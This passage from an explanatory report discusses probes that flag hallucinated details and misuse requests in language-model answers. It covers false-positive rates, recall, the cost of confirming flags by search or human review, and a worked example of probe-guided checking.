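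Studies usually report recall at a 10% false-positive rate, which is far too high for most products. An answer with 50 correct details would get five false flags on average. At 0.7%, the selected Gemini probe's rate on ordinary short prompts, about one false flag would appear in every three such answers. But a stricter threshold would also catch fewer real errors. At the 10% rate, the best probe from Obeso and colleagues catches 72% of errors in long answers. They concluded that "practical reliability remains insufficient for production deployment", citing this recall and the loss of about half the correct answers when the system abstained.

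False alarms can't be the whole explanation, though. Requests for help with cyberattacks are probably much rarer than factual errors, and a larger share of flags are wrong when the target is rarer. Google still deployed misuse probes. One likely reason is that a language model can recheck a doubtful prompt with little compute, because the evidence is mostly in the prompt.

When a probe flags a date or citation as doubtful, a second model may not have the right answer either. Confirming the flag then takes a web search or a human expert, both of which Prasad and colleagues consider too slow and costly to supply rewards during training. The Rakuten and Gemini probes avoid this problem because they look for things a reader can recognise in the text.

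A hallucination probe could still reduce the number of searches. If a probe flags 16 of an answer's 100 details, including 7 of its 10 fabrications, searching for only those 16 would save 84 searches and remove most of the false alarms, but three fabrications would go unchecked. The product would also have to delay the answer until the searches finished, or show users claims it might have to withdraw.
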